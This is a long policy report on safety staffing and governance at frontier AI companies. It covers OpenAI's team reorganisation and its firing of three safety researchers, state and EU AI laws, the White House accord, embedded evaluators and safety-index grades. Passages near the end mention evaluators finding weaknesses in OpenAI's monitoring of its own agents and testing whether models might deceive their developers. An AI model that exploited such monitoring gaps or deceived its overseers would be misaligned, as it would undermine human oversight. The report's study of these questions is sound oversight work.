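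Neither central teams nor integrated safety staff have done well in the cases we know about. The former employee who could not find out who was responsible for safety promises was describing OpenAI while Preparedness existed, and a central team should prevent that confusion. The two employees who warned about monitoring had the early knowledge that supporters of integration want, but executives reportedly put the schedule first. Leike's team was central and ran short of computing power. In each case the safety staff lacked the authority to make others give up time or resources, and moving them elsewhere in the company would not have given them that authority.

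I think a mixture is best, with specialists working alongside developers and a small central group that compares their findings and takes disagreements to the board. Jain's department could work roughly this way if she has staff to compare the findings. If she has only three leaders reporting to her, she has to do it herself on top of her other duties as head of safety.

OpenAI also absorbs specialist teams outside safety. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* reports that in November 2026 the company broke up its robotics team and divided the staff between research under Chen and product work under Brockman. This makes it less likely that the July changes came from a particular hostility to safety. But the same reorganisation does more harm to a safety team, because its members may have to tell their new colleagues that their model is too dangerous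 to release.

### The work before and after July

System cards are the obvious place to check whether integration weakened the safety work. If it did, later cards might cover fewer dangers, list fewer outside testers or describe the safeguards more vaguely.

OpenAI's published account of Astra shows no sign of this for cyberattacks. The tests that led the company to call the model Critical took place in August, after the reported disbanding, so the cyber specialists, whoever managed them, were still finding unwelcome results. OpenAI also named its safeguards when it released the model.

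The biological work is harder to judge, partly because the earlier record was poor. OpenAI reportedly had trouble with dangerous answers from GPT-5 in the second half of 2025, when the Preparedness team still existed, apparently without a permanent head. Since a central team didn't prevent that failure, later failures would not by themselves show that breaking up the team was the cause.

A comparison made this soon would also favour OpenAI, because specialists who worked together until July had designed many of the tests the company could use in September. Even if the biologists and cyber experts stopped talking to each other that summer, the autumn scores would look the same. The damage would appear a year or two later, when a test had become too easy and nobody had replaced it, or when nobody was responsible for a new danger.

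Outside scrutiny of OpenAI increased after July, but it mostly concerned models that act on their own. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, looked into the Hugging Face attack. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company saying that their first work will focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. The assessors are therefore unlikely to find out whether the biological tests have got worse.

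### Changes at other companies

Anthropic moved staff in the opposite direction in August 2026, when it transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The number transferred was nearly five times the 32 openings Axios had counted in July. Moving engineers also costs Anthropic more than hiring, because they stop building products it could sell.

Security is the part of this that bears on misuse, because someone who stole a Claude model could run it without classifiers or account bans. Any large software company needs reliability and privacy. A product engineer can't judge whether a chemistry answer is dangerous. The transfer adds people who can protect the model and the systems around it, but no one who could replace a biologist or a nuclear specialist.

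It also does not settle whether safety work should be central or distributed. In mid-2025, Anthropic's Dangerous Asymmetric Harms group both assessed weapons and cyber risks and built defences against them. This was already close to the mixture of central oversight and practical involvement that both sides want.

Google DeepMind already split this work with other Google teams in 2025, and nobody took that as proof that Google had stopped caring about weapons. Critics reacted differently to OpenAI because it had built a public framework around a central team, then reportedly dissolved that team when the framework was under the most strain.

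### The October dismissals

On 1 October, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They worked on alignment and on keeping models' reasoning visible to people, not on weapons, but their case matters to anyone at OpenAI who might want to discuss a danger with an outsider.

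On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported, based on a leak, that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI investigated the leak, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of those called in had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI called the three researchers into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

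OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described publicly. The leaders said the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that, and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. A spokeswoman added that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

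The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. They also say OpenAI has not told them in writing what they did wrong. What it told them in person varied:

- Korbak says the company objected to the way he communicated with METR. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job".
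- Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal with Greenblatt, which he says contained no company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.
- Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, and says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem.

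Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect. Neither side can produce the disappearing messages to show whether what the researchers wrote was harmless. Still, OpenAI could have privately given each researcher a written reason, and by the researchers' account it did not.

The two explanations are also compatible. Many employees may break a rule, and a company can choose to enforce it only against the one who has been arguing with management. To test whether that happened here, we would need to know how OpenAI treats other staff who message outsiders on Signal.

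In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired two members of its Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be rational even if OpenAI's account is true. Staff know that three people lost their jobs after contact with outsiders, and they don't know exactly what was allowed. A biosecurity tester who wants to compare findings with a government laboratory might decide not to.

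Clearer rules would help. Anthropic has told its staff they should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. An employee can follow that rule without guessing what an investigator might later think.

The dispute has continued. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees to ask that the company keep working with outside evaluators, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed with their recommendations. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November. According to Constantin, the lawmakers complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter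 had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. That has not happened. METR is one of the four assessors that signed agreements in November. But assessors at Apollo Research, another of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. An employee with a complaint about OpenAI's managers would still have to let the company know about the conversation.

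## What do laws and outside assessors require the companies to show?

No law yet specifies how many weapons specialists or investigators a frontier AI company must employ, or what those people must know. State laws in the US mostly require companies to publish their safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents. A European code comes closer to a staffing rule, because companies that sign it promise to assign responsibility for the largest risks and give the people responsible enough resources. Outside assessors have no legal powers, so they depend on what companies publish or agree to show them.

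| Rule | What the company must say | What it must do | Whom it must employ |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents and summaries of some risk assessments | Follow its own framework; protect certain whistleblowers | Nobody in particular |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same, without the whistleblower protection | Nobody in particular |
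| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as New York, plus audit results | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | An outside auditor |
| EU code, safety chapter | Give regulators a framework and a report on each model | Assess and reduce the largest risks | People with assigned duties and "appropriate" resources |
| White House accord | Nothing to the public | Monitor its models; work with an outside evaluator; set up a board committee | An internal team that checks the controls |

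### California, New York and Illinois

The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, judge their safeguards and make sure staff carry out the process. They must follow that framework and must not make materially false statements about the risks.

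The law therefore covers conduct as well as paperwork, but the company writes most of the rules it has to follow. If its framework promises that two biologists will review every model, releasing a model after only one of them has reviewed it would be a violation. One biologist might be enough if the framework promises only a suitable expert review. Because a specific promise creates a legal risk that a vague one doesn't, the law gives companies a reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks.

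Companies report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill. On a plain reading, misuse counts as an incident only if somebody has actually been harmed. None of the five biological cases that Anthropic published in September would seem to qualify. A threat intelligence team could spend a year catching suspects without the company having to send the state a single incident report. (Whether companies should have to report such users to the authorities is a separate question.)

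The whistleblower protection applies most directly to these teams because it covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they warn the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same worry to METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, would probably not be protected.

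New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that earlier drafts required third-party audits and protected whistleblowers, but that the final act does neither. An amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million and a repeat violation $3 million. But the state also created an office that can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office is part of the department that supervises New York's banks, so its officials may be used to asking who manages a company's risks.

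Illinois kept the audits, so from 2028 developers above the same revenue threshold must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement among the three states. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill also sets rules on what the auditors may see and what the company must publish. Its list of what a framework must cover includes internal governance, but not the size or skills of a team.

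Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a step from documents that developers write themselves to independent verification. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but a compliance audit doesn't assess whether those promises were adequate. A company could still pass if it promised too few tests or assigned them to people who don't know enough chemistry.

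### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market or society. The act says little about how to do this, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, gives more detail. The code is voluntary, and its Safety and Security chapter concerns only a few developers, according to the Commission's questions and answers. A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

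The chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore promised to assess nuclear risk, though neither has a nuclear threshold in its main safety framework.

One commitment in the chapter deals with the organisation itself, and it has three parts. First, the company must define who is responsible for what at every level:

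- *Oversight* means supervising the whole process, for example through a committee of the board.
- *Ownership* means managing the risks day to day. This can belong to the head of research or product, whose work creates them.
- *Support and monitoring* means helping the owners and checking on them, as a chief risk officer might.
- *Assurance* means telling the board, or a similar body, whether the whole arrangement works.

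The code describes one arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough. In it, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. This matters for OpenAI, whose safety teams have reported to a vice president of research and safety since July. OpenAI is not necessarily breaking its promise, because the code allows other arrangements and the company may have given the monitoring job to someone else. But this is the only rule here that addresses whether the same person should lead both safety and research.

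Under the second part, top management must make sure that the people with these responsibilities have staff, money, information and computing power appropriate to the risks. Including computing power is sensible, since Superalignment's leader complained that his researchers couldn't get enough. The third part is a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions and the company does not retaliate against people who take a well-founded concern to the authorities.

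The word "appropriate" is weak because the code sets no minimum number of specialists, share of spending or qualifications. A company could assign biological risk to one overworked microbiologist and call that appropriate, and a regulator who disagreed would need to know how much work there was. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for a hypothetical developer, has headings for responsibilities, resources and risk culture, which shows that a company can at least write these things down. The public may never read what a company writes, because signatories send the full framework to the Commission but need to publish only a summary, and only when that helps to manage the risks.

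Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the EU's whole code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025, when the European Commission (2025) published its list of signatories. Meta refused to sign any of it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. In July 2026, outside reviewers said they had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, although the company had promised a year earlier to provide resources for one.

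### What enforcement there has been

The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027. California's law was already in force in 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers that August. No fine from California or the Commission appears to have become public by late November, which may mean that the companies complied or that regulators had hardly begun to investigate.

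The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The inquiry doesn't depend on any of these laws.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the summer of 2026. New York or Illinois could demand $3 million for a repeat violation, about 24 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Europe's maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, that is nearly $2 billion.

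A company that breaks its own safety rules could be fined, and the finding would also embarrass it in front of customers and investors. But a possible $1 million penalty won't do much to help safety staff persuade the company to wait another month before a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

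The signatories promised to monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator is to check it again, and an independent committee of the board is to receive the reports. The examples don't include nuclear weapons, although the words "such as" mean the commitment could still cover them.

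According to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will "empower an internal team" to make sure that its controls work and any problems get fixed. This is the only American commitment that mentions a team. Such a team is useful because the people who build a filter are badly placed to judge it. But the accord doesn't specify how large the team should be, what its members should know or whether they can stop a release, so a company could give the title to a group it already has.

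Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method for the outside check. Two companies could therefore hire different firms, ask them different questions and both announce that they had passed. The signatories did agree to meet and develop shared standards, and a new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That deadline would fall in early February 2027.

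### Evaluators inside the companies

Two weeks before the accord, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. An embedded evaluator can watch training, read internal documents and question staff, while an outside tester usually sees only the model. This access matters a great deal for judging a team, because testers can't tell from a finished model whether the team's biologists had time to do their work.

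The companies and the evaluators first had to agree on who would control the results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports. However, the details a company most wants to keep confidential may also be the evidence that a model is dangerous.

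So far, Anthropic has gone further. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees were working inside the company with nearly the same access as its own risk staff, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

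Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, looks weaker. Anthropic says an evaluator should not depend on the company financially, yet it will pay Accenture directly, and Tom's Guide notes that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture could survive without Anthropic's money, but a consultant who writes a damning report may still upset colleagues who sell Claude to clients. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business with a company should do this job. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms it has not worked with before.

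OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to thezvi. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

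The blogger argues that this does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right, since employees don't normally need the company's help to talk to a colleague. But the agreements give outsiders much more than a system card does. In October METR reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and had found several new ones.

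Little of this work concerns misuse by people. OpenAI's assessors are starting with alignment, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report cover misalignment and automated research. The main exception is SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation and one of the partners in Anthropic's new access scheme. Starting with models that act on their own makes sense after the summer's incidents. But for now, outsiders will learn more about whether Claude or GPT might deceive its developer than about whether enough people read the conversations that a weapons filter flags.

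Even with very good access, evaluators can learn only so much from a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that test results are very hard to generalize beyond the specific setting of the test. For example, an evaluator who confirms that a filter stopped 500 attacks may still not know what the next attacker will try.

### The grades

The best-known outside grading of these companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but a panel of seven academics and governance experts does the grading. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains, and sent each company a survey. The experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew about, and chose how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their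 grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | D |

The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, scored D- or F overall. The index did not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

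The risk assessment column comes closest to a grade for preventing misuse, which has no column of its own. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, uplift trials and outside testing. The panel complained that no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model the institute examined. Anthropic had reported a virology trial with Mythos Preview, a restricted model, so the panel's finding seems to depend on which models count as flagships. One reviewer also faulted Meta's framework on chemical and biological risks.

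The governance grade is an even rougher guide to the teams. It covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers, and no indicator in the index measures how many people work on weapons or cyberattack risks. Elsewhere, the reviewers objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a little credit for having dedicated safety teams.

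The grades are based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, so they do not reflect OpenAI's July reorganisation, the Hugging Face attack or the embedded evaluators.

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, assesses only the companies' published frameworks. Its 2025 comparison, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks did not state in numbers how much risk the company would accept, or what would make it pause.

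SaferAI and the institute both judge the frameworks too vague, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the frameworks domain. They also use very different scales. The institute's panel gave the best framework a B-, while SaferAI's best score was 35%. The order of the companies and the reasons for the marks are therefore more useful than the marks themselves.

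Google DeepMind told the Guardian in July 2025 that assessments by the institute and SaferAI did not account for all of the company's safety work. The institute largely concedes the general point, saying that companies control what they disclose, that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

Suppose one company has ten biologists and publishes their job descriptions, their tests and a long account of how they advise on releases. Another has 30 better biologists but publishes nothing, because its lawyers worry about lawsuits and its security staff worry about terrorists. A panel that relies on public documents will give the first company the higher grade, because it can't honestly give the second credit for staff it doesn't know about.

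The index also rewards disclosure directly, because information sharing is one of its six domains. Leaving that domain out makes little difference. With the published letter grades converted to numbers, Anthropic's average falls from about 2.55 to 2.40, OpenAI's from 2.10 to 1.98 and Google DeepMind's from 1.95 to 1.80, and the order stays the same. Disclosure has a larger effect on the other five domains, where it supplies most of the evidence. This probably helps explain why companies that didn't answer the survey did badly. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond, and three of them got an F.

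Disclosure is still worth rewarding, because others can find mistakes in a published test, and regulators and employees can hold a company to a published promise. A company with nothing to hide also has an incentive to say so. But publishing work doesn't show that it is good. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse. Two months later, Anthropic received the highest grade in the index, partly for its transparency.
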